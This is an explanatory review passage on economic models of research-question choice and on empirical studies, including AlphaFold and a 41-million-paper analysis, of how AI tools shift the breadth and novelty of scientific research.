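The models so far mostly take the question as given and describe how fast researchers can answer it. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2025) model the choice of question. They place all possible questions in a field on an endless line, with similar questions close together. Each question has one answer, and the answers along the line follow a random path that wanders up and down without jumping (a Brownian motion). Knowing one answer therefore helps people guess the answers to nearby questions, much as the shape of one protein helps biologists guess the shapes of similar ones.

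A researcher can either fill a gap between two known answers, which Carnehl and Schneider call deepening knowledge, or go beyond the last known answer, which they call expanding it.

### How good the guesses are

Suppose people know the answers at positions 0 and 4 on the line, and that these answers are 10 and 14. Their best guess at position 2 is 12. The variance of a guess is its average squared error, and inside a gap it is

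variance = d × (X − d) ÷ X

where X is the length of the gap and d is the distance to the nearest known answer. At the midpoint of this gap, the variance is 2 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1. Beyond the last known answer, nothing on the far side pins the path down, and the variance is simply d. At position 8, which is 4 units past the last known answer, the best guess is still 14 but the variance is 4.

Knowledge is valuable in this model because people act on their guesses, as a doctor does when choosing a dose. Acting on a guess is worth 1 − variance ÷ q on average, and doing nothing is worth 0, so q is the largest variance at which it makes sense to act. If q is 1, people act on every question in a gap of up to 4 units. The total value of the questions in such a gap is X − X² ÷ 6, where X is the gap's length.

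A discovery beyond the last known answer creates a new gap between the two and is worth as much as that gap. A discovery 2 units away is worth 1.33, one 3 units away is worth 1.5, and one 4 units away is worth 1.33 again. A wider gap contains more questions but makes the guesses about each of them less accurate, so the value is highest at 3 units.

A researcher could instead answer the question at the midpoint of the 4-unit gap. That would replace one gap worth 1.33 with two worth 1.33 each, a gain of 1.33, which is slightly less than the gain from going 3 units beyond the frontier. In a 6-unit gap, people don't act on the questions in the middle, and the gap is worth only 1.15. Splitting it into two 3-unit gaps gains 1.85. Carnehl and Schneider find that filling a gap is worth more than going beyond the frontier once the gap is longer than about 4.3 units.

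### Research costs and moonshots

Researchers also have to find the answer, and may fail. In the model, they search a range of possible answers around the best guess, at a cost that rises with the square of the range's width. For a 68 per cent chance of success, they have to search one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) on each side of the guess. That range is 2 units wide at the midpoint of the 4-unit gap and 4 units wide at position 8, so the same chance of success costs four times as much there.

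Because of these costs, researchers who go beyond the frontier take steps of between 2 and 3 units. Gaps that short aren't worth going back to fill, so knowledge grows outward one step at a time. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that researchers choose questions that are too narrow and too often fail to answer them.

Their remedy is an occasional "moonshot", a question much further out than a researcher would choose. A step of 6 units is worth only 1.15 at first, but it lets the next researcher work at the midpoint of the new gap. The variance there is 1.5, half of what it would be at the end of another 3-unit step, and success is worth more. In the model, moonshots are worthwhile if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

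Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, shows how much the case for moonshots depends on research costs. Without these costs, two ordinary steps of 3 units produce the same two gaps as a moonshot of 6 units followed by a discovery at its midpoint, and the ordinary steps are worth more after the first step. The case for moonshots therefore rests on making later researchers less likely to fail. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, a single failure ends progress for good, because researchers with the same knowledge repeat the same search. A milder assumption about failure would probably weaken the case for moonshots.

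### AI for scientists

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, adds AI to this model. He assumes that AI is good at interpolation, or inferring answers that lie between known ones, but no help beyond them. For example, if researchers know what a drug does at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. The consequences depend on whether scientists or the people who apply their findings use the AI.

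AI for scientists makes it cheaper to fill gaps in knowledge but not to go beyond the frontier. In a simplified version of the model, research always succeeds and costs 0.3 per unit of variance. A researcher who expands the frontier takes a step of 2.1 units, for a net gain of 0.74. Filling a 3.2-unit gap has a net gain of only 0.61, so the researcher expands. If AI made filling the gap free, the net gain would rise to 0.85 and the researcher would fill it instead.

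Gans finds that this kind of AI encourages scientists to consolidate what they know, but in the simplified version the effect is temporary. Once researchers have filled the longer gaps, they return to steps of 2.1 units, which create gaps too short to be worth filling even if filling them took no effort.

### AI for people who use the findings

AI for decision-makers, such as doctors, has a less obvious effect, because it changes what a discovery is worth. Suppose AI answers any question perfectly in a gap no longer than R, its reach, and doesn't help in longer gaps. Every question within reach is then worth the full 1, so a step of length d is worth d if d is no more than R. A longer step is worth the same as without AI, which is at most 1.5.

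If research costs nothing, scientists only have to compare R with 1.5. This gives three cases:

- **Weak AI, with R below 1.5.** Scientists ignore it and take steps of 3 units, because these are worth more than any step within the AI's reach.
- **Moderate AI, with R from 1.5 up to 3.** Scientists take steps of exactly R, which are shorter than they would take without AI. If R is 2, a step of 2 units is worth 2, compared with 1.5 for a step of 3.
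- **Strong AI, with R of 3 or more.** Scientists again take steps of R, but these are now at least as long as before. If R is 4, a step of 4 units is worth 4, compared with 1.33 without AI.

As AI improves, the length of a step therefore stays at 3 for a while, halves when R reaches 1.5, and then rises past 3. For other values of q, the boundaries are 1.5q and 3q. Research costs lower both boundaries. In the simplified version with a cost of 0.3, they fall to 1.05 and 2.1. Gans calls the behaviour in the moderate case "working to the AI". Scientists can behave this way without using AI themselves, as long as they know that doctors or engineers will use it.

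The halving is sudden because Gans assumes that AI is perfect within its reach and useless outside it. He expects the same pattern with more realistic AI, but with gradual changes.

Gans regards the shorter steps in the moderate case as an efficiency gain, since each discovery is worth more. This holds if AI never improves. With a reach (R) of 2, ten steps of 2 units are worth 20 and ten steps of 3 are worth 15. But if R later rises to 3, the ten longer steps become worth 30, while the shorter ones are still worth 20. Scientists who choose questions to suit current tools could therefore leave less for better tools to work with later. Even with a fixed reach, Gans finds a range in which a far-sighted funder would want longer steps than scientists choose.

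AI can also make an existing gap more attractive. When R is 2, AI can't help anywhere in the 4-unit gap from the first example. One discovery at the midpoint creates two gaps of 2 units, both within reach, and raises the value of the whole gap from 1.33 to 4. That gain of 2.67 is larger than the 2 that a researcher could get by expanding, so AI reverses the original choice. (Gans counts the full 4 as the gain, which overstates it, because people were already acting on their guesses in that gap.)

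Gans argues that this strengthens the case for moonshots, because a single further discovery can make a long gap one that AI can fill. But AI also raises the value of ordinary steps. If research costs nothing, two steps of 2 units give the same result as a moonshot of 4 units followed by a discovery at its midpoint, and the two steps bring benefits sooner.

The assumption that AI can't go beyond what people know looks weaker than it did in 2025. Writing about OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz's judgement that the proof's construction is completely new, which is hard to describe as filling a gap. The assumption still seems reasonable where AI depends on measurements, as with drug doses.

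### When longer steps slow growth

Strong AI seems good for science in this model, because scientists explore further and AI fills the gaps they leave. Gans (2025), in *Growth in AI Knowledge*, reaches a less favourable result when he puts similar AI into a model of the whole economy. AI with a long reach again encourages exploration, which leaves known answers further apart. But researchers in Gans's model are more productive where knowledge is dense, so the wider spacing makes later research harder. Growth can slow even though AI makes its users more productive. According to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary of the result, more modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find.

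One odd implication is that a monopoly supplier of AI could be better for society than competing suppliers, because it would restrict adoption and prevent excessive exploration. This is a weak basis for policy until someone measures how much research productivity depends on the density of existing knowledge. The two models differ mainly on this dependence. If AI can fill in missing answers for scientists doing research as well as for doctors choosing doses, thinly spread knowledge should do much less harm.

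### Distant ideas and faster rivals

*Bridging Distant Ideas*, which Bazzichi and colleagues first posted in April 2026, predicts almost the reverse of Gans's pattern. In its model, research becomes more adventurous as AI takes over the first research tasks, and may become less so later. Following Weitzman, the model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, and it measures novelty by the distance between the ideas a firm combines. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they do.

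AI raises the success rate for every combination of ideas, and most for distant ones. In the main simulation, when AI does half of the research tasks instead of none, the success rate is 1.6 times as high for ideas one unit apart and 2.7 times as high for ideas two units apart. This effect alone would lead firms to combine ideas that are further apart.

Competition pushes in the other direction. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival replaces its product, and combining distant ideas opens up more opportunities for rivals. Suppose that firms discount future profits at 5 per cent a year, and that rivals replace ordinary innovations at a rate of 2 per cent a year and distant ones at 3 per cent. An innovation is worth its yearly profit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the replacement rate. If both innovations earn the same yearly profit, the distant one is worth 12.5 per cent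 less. If AI makes rivals ten times as fast, the replacement rates rise to 20 and 30 per cent, and the distant innovation is worth 29 per cent less. Firms may then prefer to combine closer ideas, even though AI has made distant ones easier to combine.

In the main simulation, firms choose the most distant ideas when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks. With larger rewards for distant ideas, more opportunities for rivals and weaker crowding among firms, the peak comes at about 25 per cent. In that second case, growth rises until AI does about 70 per cent of the tasks and then falls. It keeps rising after the peak in distance because more frequent discoveries make up for smaller ones. Bazzichi and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. Without the assumption that distant ideas give rivals more to build on, more automation would never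 lead firms to choose closer ideas.

They also find that firms choose ideas that are closer together than is best for society. This holds whenever each innovation raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172 per cent, as almost any real innovation would. They suggest that stronger and longer-lasting patents might encourage more radical research. The argument applies much better to companies than to universities, where scientists usually gain from citations when others build on their discoveries.

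### The streetlight effect

Research can also narrow because everyone can see the same promising result, even if AI's abilities don't change. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) study this possibility in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. The effect is named after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

In their theory, several people choose among projects whose value may be low, medium or high. Everyone chooses once, sees the value of every project that anyone tried, and then chooses again. Several people can pick the same project without reducing each other's reward.

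One of their numerical examples has five people and five projects. A project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. With no information at the start, each person tries a different project. Each earns 3.6 on average in the first round and 11.0 in the second, when everyone can switch to the best project, for a total of 14.6.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Picking it in both rounds earns 12, while exploring alone earns 3.6 in the first round and an average of 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. Everyone therefore picks the known project, and nobody finds out whether another is worth 15. Each person earns 2.6 less than they would without this accurate information. If four of the five people explored the other projects, those four would earn about 14.9 each, but each of them would earn more by picking the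 known project while the others explored.

Information about a known project does harm only if the project is good enough to attract individual researchers but worse than what the group could find. Information about a poor project does almost no harm, and information about an excellent one helps.

### The experiment with hidden gems

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the theory in a pre-registered online experiment in December 2024, with 180 participants recruited in Vienna. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60 per cent probability), a ruby (20 per cent) or a diamond (20 per cent). Diamonds were worth most and topazes least. In one version, a diamond was worth 11, a ruby 6 and a topaz 1. Each person played 20 rounds, for a total of 720 group rounds.

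In 240 of these rounds, players began with no information. In the others, everyone saw what one mountain contained before choosing. The table compares the rounds with and without this information.

| Gem shown at the start | Rounds | Group earnings | Share of hidden mountains explored | Chance of finding a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz (low) | 120 | No significant change | No measurable change | No reduction |
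| Ruby (medium) | 240 | About 5% lower | 38.6 points lower | 56% lower |
| Diamond (high) | 120 | 44.5 points higher | Little need to explore | Already found |

Earnings fall only slightly because a ruby is a fairly good prize. With gems worth 1, 6 and 11, the theory itself predicts a loss of only about 7 per cent. The chance of finding a diamond falls much more, and that may matter more in science, because later researchers can keep using a breakthrough for far longer than two rounds.

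Rivalry weakened the effect. When at most three players could profit from the same mountain, showing a ruby no longer reduced earnings. It still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points and the chance of finding a diamond by 24.5 points, although the estimate for diamonds is only weakly significant. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared.

### Genes and the light from early results

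Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Early studies of Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, found a gene moderately linked to the disease. Researchers concentrated on that gene and did not identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

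Two cases are weak evidence, so the researchers also compared 3,864 diseases, using a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to report a breakthrough afterwards than if all the early candidates were poor. On average, finding a moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years.

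Diseases with a moderately promising gene might be harder to explain. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have it too. Scientists tended to study these shared genes first, and it was partly luck whether those genes included a moderately promising one for a given disease. Estimates based on this variation confirmed the main result. This makes the finding considerably more convincing, although it still relies on a database score to measure how promising a gene was.

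Neither the experiment nor the gene data tests the effect of AI. An AI program could act as a street lamp if it directed every laboratory to the same moderately good candidate. But predictive models usually rank many candidates, and in the theory the harm comes from information about only one candidate. AI that showed researchers several promising options might lead them to explore different ones.

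### Telling the explanations apart

A fall in the novelty of research after scientists adopt AI would fit all of these accounts, so evidence of narrowing in publications can't show which is right. The accounts do make different predictions about when research should narrow:

- **If AI makes gaps cheaper to fill**, scientists who use it should move towards questions between known results, whether or not anyone uses AI to apply the findings.
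- **If scientists work to the AI that others use**, the distance between new results should match the reach of that AI. It should shrink when the AI first becomes useful and grow as it improves. This should happen even among scientists who don't use AI.
- **If firms fear replacement**, novelty should rise at first and fall only when AI does a large enough share of research. The fall should be greatest where rivals can quickly replace an innovation.
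- **If the streetlight effect is responsible**, research should narrow after a moderately good result but not after a poor one, and it should narrow least where scientists who choose the same project have to compete for the reward.

The effect of competition would be especially useful to test. Bazzichi and colleagues predict that faster replacement by rivals discourages distant combinations, while Hoelzemann and colleagues predict that rivalry over the same project encourages exploration. Both effects could occur because they involve different kinds of competition, so a study would have to measure each kind separately.

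The most informative evidence would come from tracking several fields through successive generations of AI tools and recording how far each new question was from the nearest known answer. Most fields have no agreed measure of that distance. Biologists can approximate it better than most researchers by comparing the amino-acid sequence of a newly studied protein with those of proteins whose shapes they already know.

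## AlphaFold and the proteins that biologists study

Protein research gives economists an unusually clear test of how AI affects research, because a powerful predictive model arrived suddenly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, or structure, which largely determines what it does in the cell. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA and have done so for hundreds of millions of proteins. They have found the structures of less than 0.1 per cent of these by experiment, because a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

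In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers make the protein and grow it into crystals, fire X-rays at the crystals to record a pattern, and work out which structure would produce that pattern. Most attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, report that a large American programme set up to find structures efficiently succeeded with fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected.

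AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure by comparing its sequence with those of related proteins in other species. It looks for pairs of amino acids that tend to change together, because such pairs probably touch in the folded protein. In 2020, AlphaFold's second version averaged nearly 90 out of 100 in a blind competition whose judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016, winning teams had rarely averaged more than 40.

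In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predicted structures for free. A year later it had released more than 200 million. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures biologists already knew, but most proteins gained their first structure. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event affected one group much more than another without anyone planning a study. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) used it to measure how biologists responded.

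### Why biologists kept doing experiments

Hill and Stein first asked whether predictions had replaced experiments. They counted 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits hardly changed after the July 2021 release, and neither did the number of papers reporting such structures in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of the period, over 60 per cent of new deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

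Hill and Stein found that structural biologists shifted only slightly toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold scores its confidence in each prediction from 0 to 100, and the average score of the proteins that laboratories solved fell by only about one point.

Scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for. Predictions also leave out things that experimenters want to know. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug researcher may need its shape when a particular molecule is attached.

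Predictions also make some experiments easier. In the last stage of crystallography, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits the X-ray pattern. This technique, called molecular replacement, generally requires a solved protein that shares at least 30 per cent of the new protein's sequence. AlphaFold can supply a starting structure when no such protein is available. Among crystal structures with no detectable similarity to any solved protein, the share found by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting structures that researchers named when using the technique on proteins with no close solved relative.

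The extra help was too narrow to change the total much. Only 13 per cent of the structures in the sample lacked a close solved relative, and researchers with a good starting structure still have to grow the crystals. Crystallography therefore looks like an example of the bottlenecks in Benjamin Jones's model, because AI speeds up one stage while people still do the others.

### More research on proteins without a known structure

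AlphaFold had a larger effect on biologists who use protein structures but do not determine them themselves. Andrea Pauli's group had found that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction. The prediction led the group to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea.

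Hill and Stein measured how common such cases were using SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to the papers that add substantially to knowledge about it. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and left out papers about structures themselves. About 8 per cent of the proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold.

The solved proteins had nearly nine times as many papers each between 2017 and 2020, so Hill and Stein compared percentage changes rather than changes in the number of papers. Their key assumption is that without AlphaFold, research on both groups would have grown or shrunk at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the release. AlphaFold's average confidence was also almost identical for both, at 87.8 and 87.5, so better predictions for one group can't explain the result.

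The table compares yearly averages for 2022 to 2024 with those for 2017 to 2021. The first two columns of changes follow from Hill and Stein's published coefficients.

| Measure | Solved proteins | Unsolved proteins | Unsolved relative to solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers linked to a protein | −39% | −29% | +16% |
| Papers divided among the proteins they cover | −39% | −26% | +22% |
| Papers about one protein only | −38% | −23% | +25% |
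| Published tests of possible drug molecules | −44% | −43% | +2% (not significant) |

The relative increase in papers reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024, the upper end of Hill and Stein's headline range of 15 to 40 per cent. The increase appeared in five of the six largest research categories, including protein function and disease.

The counts fall in both groups, probably because curators take time to add recent papers. This lag is a weakness, because if curators added papers on little-known proteins first, the counts for those proteins would also show a relative increase in recent years.

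When papers are divided among the proteins they cover, unsolved proteins received about 44 per cent of the research before AlphaFold. A 22 per cent increase relative to solved proteins raises that share to about 49 per cent. This shift is substantial, but the average solved protein would still receive about 12 times as much research as the average unsolved one.

Hill and Stein ran several further checks:

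- **A broader definition of "solved".** When they also counted proteins with a solved relative sharing 30 per cent of the sequence, the increase shrank to between 7 and 17 per cent but remained statistically significant.
- **Proteins without predictions.** DeepMind released no predictions for proteins of fewer than 15 amino acids. Research on slightly longer unsolved proteins grew much faster than research on these, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from a twofold to a 200-fold increase, so it supports only the direction of the effect.
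- **Citations.** By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers about solved ones.

Only about 2 per cent of all the papers cited AlphaFold, so the citation evidence is weaker than it first appears. Even if none of those papers would have existed without AlphaFold, they would explain only a small part of the increase. If AlphaFold caused the increase, most of it must have come from biologists who used predictions without citing them or who followed up other people's leads.

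Separate data make the result more convincing. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used software to identify the genes mentioned in 2.89 million papers, so their counts don't depend on SwissProt's curators. Among papers that use structural information, the share studying genes with no experimental structure had been falling but began rising after 2021. By 2025 it was about 5 percentage points higher than the trend in other gene papers would imply. Work on human genes that an earlier study identified as neglected also increased.

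### Drug researchers had not yet followed

The last row of the table comes from ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to proteins. Such tests are an early step in drug development, well before clinical trials. Hill and Stein found no sign that drug researchers had moved towards proteins with newly predicted structures.

However, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 34 per cent, so the data don't rule out a shift in drug research as large as the one in basic research. Companies also keep many of these experiments private.

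Hill and Stein cite one estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15 per cent, so a lack of possible targets doesn't explain the delay, if it is real. A more likely reason is that a structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help patients. Researchers first showed that HIV needs an enzyme called protease to reproduce, which gave them a reason to find the enzyme's structure and design drugs to block it. For many of the newly predicted proteins, researchers have the structure but not yet that basic biology. Hill and Stein suggest that drug research may follow once biologists have done this work, but they call this speculative.

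### Where other studies agree and disagree

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study by the research group Innovation Growth Lab, compares structural biologists whose work builds on AlphaFold with a matched group of similar non-users. The AlphaFold users submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures, and their proteins tended to be less like those already solved. Their publications rose by only 2.5 per cent. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that they can't establish strict causality. The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges support from Google DeepMind for the study, which it describes as independent.

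An increase of nearly half among users can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. According to Sun and colleagues, 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold. If the researchers behind those papers had increased their output by 47 per cent and nobody else's had changed, the total would have risen by only about 7 per cent, which would be hard to see in quarterly counts. Productive researchers may also have adopted AlphaFold sooner, in which case its true effect on users' output is smaller than 47 per cent.

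Mohnen and Gans challenge the claim that experimenters moved to new territory. They measured the share of amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with reasonable confidence in each of 530,495 proteins, and tested whether experiments increased more on proteins with a higher share. For a protein with all its amino acids predicted at that level, total deposits rose by 41 per cent and follow-up structures of already solved proteins by 64 per cent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that laboratories produced were for proteins closer to ones with known structures. In Carnehl and Schneider's terms, experimenters deepened knowledge more than they expanded it. Many follow-ups showed proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, which is the kind of information AlphaFold leaves out.

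The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Laboratories with limited capacity could move from poorly predicted to well-predicted proteins without changing the total that Hill and Stein counted. But this shift would have slightly raised the average confidence score of the proteins the laboratories solved, and Hill and Stein found that it fell slightly. They also cite Jerry Qian's finding that, within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists moved away from those that were very well predicted.

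Sun and colleagues disagree with Mohnen and Gans more directly. They found that the share of experimental projects on new protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold, mainly in families that it predicts well. Their estimate of the gain assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued at the same rate. They also found that papers citing AlphaFold studied more novel proteins, but this may be because biologists who study unfamiliar proteins have the most reason to use it. It is still unclear whether AlphaFold has widened or narrowed the range of proteins that experimenters study. The evidence of widening is stronger for the much larger group of biologists who use structures in other research.

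Two studies examine how AlphaFold changed research teams, though neither measures which proteins biologists chose to study. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* examines academic laboratories that had competed to predict protein structures before the first AlphaFold beat them in 2018. According to Hill and Stein's summary, the laboratories run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) follows structural biologists after the release of AlphaFold 2 and finds that its effect on their collaboration with computer scientists weakened between 2022 and 2024. The paper suggests this happened because simpler tools let biologists manage on their own.

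### Why this tool widened attention

Free access to AlphaFold's predictions probably increased the number of biologists who could respond to them. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, find that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of papers in top journals. But free access alone can't explain why attention moved towards proteins without experimental structures, because experimental structures were already free.

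AlphaFold's coverage of nearly all known proteins explains more of why it did not cause the harm seen in the streetlight experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues. That harm came from showing everyone one moderately good option. DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions together, so no single protein stood out in the same way. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect.

Even a tool that covers everything could favour familiar subjects if it helped most with them. Sun and colleagues therefore compare a project's chance of success with and without AI. Suppose AI raises the chance from 60 to 66 per cent for a familiar protein and from 10 to 20 per cent for an obscure one. The obscure protein is still the riskier choice, but its chance has doubled, while the familiar protein's has risen by only a tenth. They call such a tool "frontier-expanding". They call a tool "data-reinforcing"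 if its proportional gains are largest where evidence is plentiful, and give traditional molecular replacement as an example, because it needs the solved structure of a related protein.

AlphaFold could help with obscure proteins because it uses sequences as well as solved structures. It learned from about 170,000 solved structures, but biologists had collected sequences for vast numbers of proteins that nobody had studied closely. AlphaFold's confidence is lower for proteins with few known relatives. The available sequence data seems to be the most important reason that attention widened, though broad coverage was also necessary and Hill and Stein's comparison can't separate the two.

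Many scientific tools won't have this advantage. Only about 1 per cent of the proteins that Hill and Stein followed had any dated ChEMBL test of a possible drug molecule between 2017 and 2024. A program trained mainly on those tests would probably predict best for proteins that drug researchers already study, and could lead them to focus even more on those proteins. AlphaFold is also an unusually favourable case because it meets the conditions of the Hassabis hypothesis well.

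Later versions of AlphaFold could have narrower effects too, because new experimental structures become training data for the next generation of AI. Mohnen and Gans found fewer first structures from unexplored protein families and fewer entirely new folds. Much of the benefit of finding such structures goes to others, as with exploratory tests in the model of prioritised search, so Mohnen and Gans conclude that laboratories will do too little of this work unless funders reward it.

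Scientists can also study a wider range of topics within a subject while more of them crowd into that subject. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson caution that their results don't rule out scientists focusing too heavily on problems that suit AI. While biologists were studying a wider range of proteins, more of them were approaching their subject through protein structure. In Sun and colleagues' data, the share of gene papers that use structural information grew by 0.10 percentage points a year before AlphaFold and 0.46 points a year afterwards.

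## Topic breadth across 41 million scientific papers

AlphaFold is one tool in one science, and the best-known study of AI across the natural sciences suggests the opposite effect. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues compared about 311,000 papers whose authors used AI with some 41 million others. They found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that AI papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics.

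### Finding the AI papers

Hao and colleagues collected 41.3 million English-language papers published between 1980 and 2025, using OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works. They included biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of using it to study something else.

The researchers trained a classifier, based on the language model BERT, to recognise AI-augmented papers from their titles and abstracts. They used articles from eight AI journals and conferences as examples of AI papers, and a random 1 per cent of the remaining papers as examples of other papers. They then used the classifier to find more AI journals and conferences, and retrained it on papers from the longer list.

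To check the results, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one. Measured against the majority verdict, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall, the share of real AI papers that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a sample contains 80 AI papers and the classifier flags 80 papers, 70 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.875, which is a good score. But because AI papers make up only 0.75 per cent of the total, wrongly flagging even one in every 1,000 of the other papers would add about 41,000 false AI papers, or 13 per cent of all those flagged.

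Hao and colleagues also define AI broadly. The most common methods included support vector machines, principal component analysis (a statistical technique from 1901) and neural networks that analyse images. Their results therefore mostly concern machine learning applied to scientific data, not chatbots.

A classifier that reads only abstracts will miss papers that mention AI only in the main text. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, tested a similar method on about 348,000 *PLOS ONE* articles and found AI methods in 2.1 per cent of the abstracts but 7.6 per cent of the full texts. Hao and colleagues' "non-AI" papers therefore probably include many whose authors used AI in a supporting role.

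### The careers of scientists who use AI

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. That is about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so most of the citation advantage comes from publishing more papers.

Junior scientists who use AI also become project leaders sooner, after an average of 7.3 years instead of 8.7. Hao and colleagues treat a paper's last author as the project's leader, the usual convention in these fields. Teams that use AI are smaller, with 2.0 junior scientists instead of 2.9 and 3.6 established ones instead of 4.0. One would expect this if AI automates some of junior scientists' work.

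These gaps don't show how much AI helps a given scientist. Well-funded and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and they would probably publish more anyway. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues also count anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, so scientists who write more papers are more likely to be counted.

Suppose half of all scientists write 4 papers in their careers, half write 40, and every paper has the same 0.75 per cent chance of using AI. About 3 per cent of the less productive scientists will have at least one AI paper, compared with 26 per cent of the more productive ones. Scientists with an AI paper will then average 36 papers each, almost twice the average of about 20 for the rest, even though using AI did not increase anyone's output.

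Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that the advantage remained. They conclude that AI itself contributes to it. The comparison accounts for differences at the start of a career, but it doesn't remove the arithmetical problem, which depends on how many papers people write later.

The earlier promotions could have a similar explanation. AI papers are concentrated in recent years. A scientist who started in 2015 can appear in the data as a leader only if promotion took ten years or less, while one who started in 1985 had forty years to be promoted. Unless the comparison matches people by starting date, AI users will seem to be promoted faster.

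### How to measure the breadth of a set of papers

To measure topic breadth, which they call "knowledge extent", Hao and colleagues turn each paper into a point in space. The procedure for each field is:

1. A language model called SPECTER 2.0 converts a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates. Papers on similar subjects get similar coordinates.
2. The researchers draw 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 non-AI papers at random. The samples have to be equal because a larger one would usually contain more unusual papers.
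3. They find the centre of each sample by averaging its coordinates.
4. They measure the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. This distance is the sample's breadth.
5. They repeat the draw 1,000 times and compare the medians.

Median topic breadth was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers were narrower in all six fields and in more than 70 per cent of the 200-plus subfields.

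The distance in step 4 runs from the centre to the farthest paper, so a single unusual paper can change the breadth a lot. For example, three papers at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3) on a flat map have their centre at (1, 1), and the farthest paper is 2 units away. If the third paper moves to (1, 6), the centre moves to (1, 2) and the breadth doubles to 4, although the other two papers haven't moved. Reassuringly, Hao and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each sample, which reflects how evenly all the papers are spread, and it was also lower for AI papers.

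Hao and colleagues measured a distance that was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers, although their abstract describes the result as a fall in the "volume" of topics. A shorter distance doesn't imply an equal percentage fall in the area covered. On a flat map, a circle whose radius is 4.63 per cent shorter has an area 9 per cent smaller. In 768 dimensions there is no sensible way to convert the distance into a number of topics, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

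### Data-rich topics and "lonely crowds"

Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the availability of data. They found that scientists used AI more on topics where data were abundant, but that AI use had almost no relationship with a topic's popularity, influence or funding. This fits the worry of Agrawal and colleagues that better prediction would draw laboratories towards subjects that already have plenty of data. Hao and colleagues are particularly concerned about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce.

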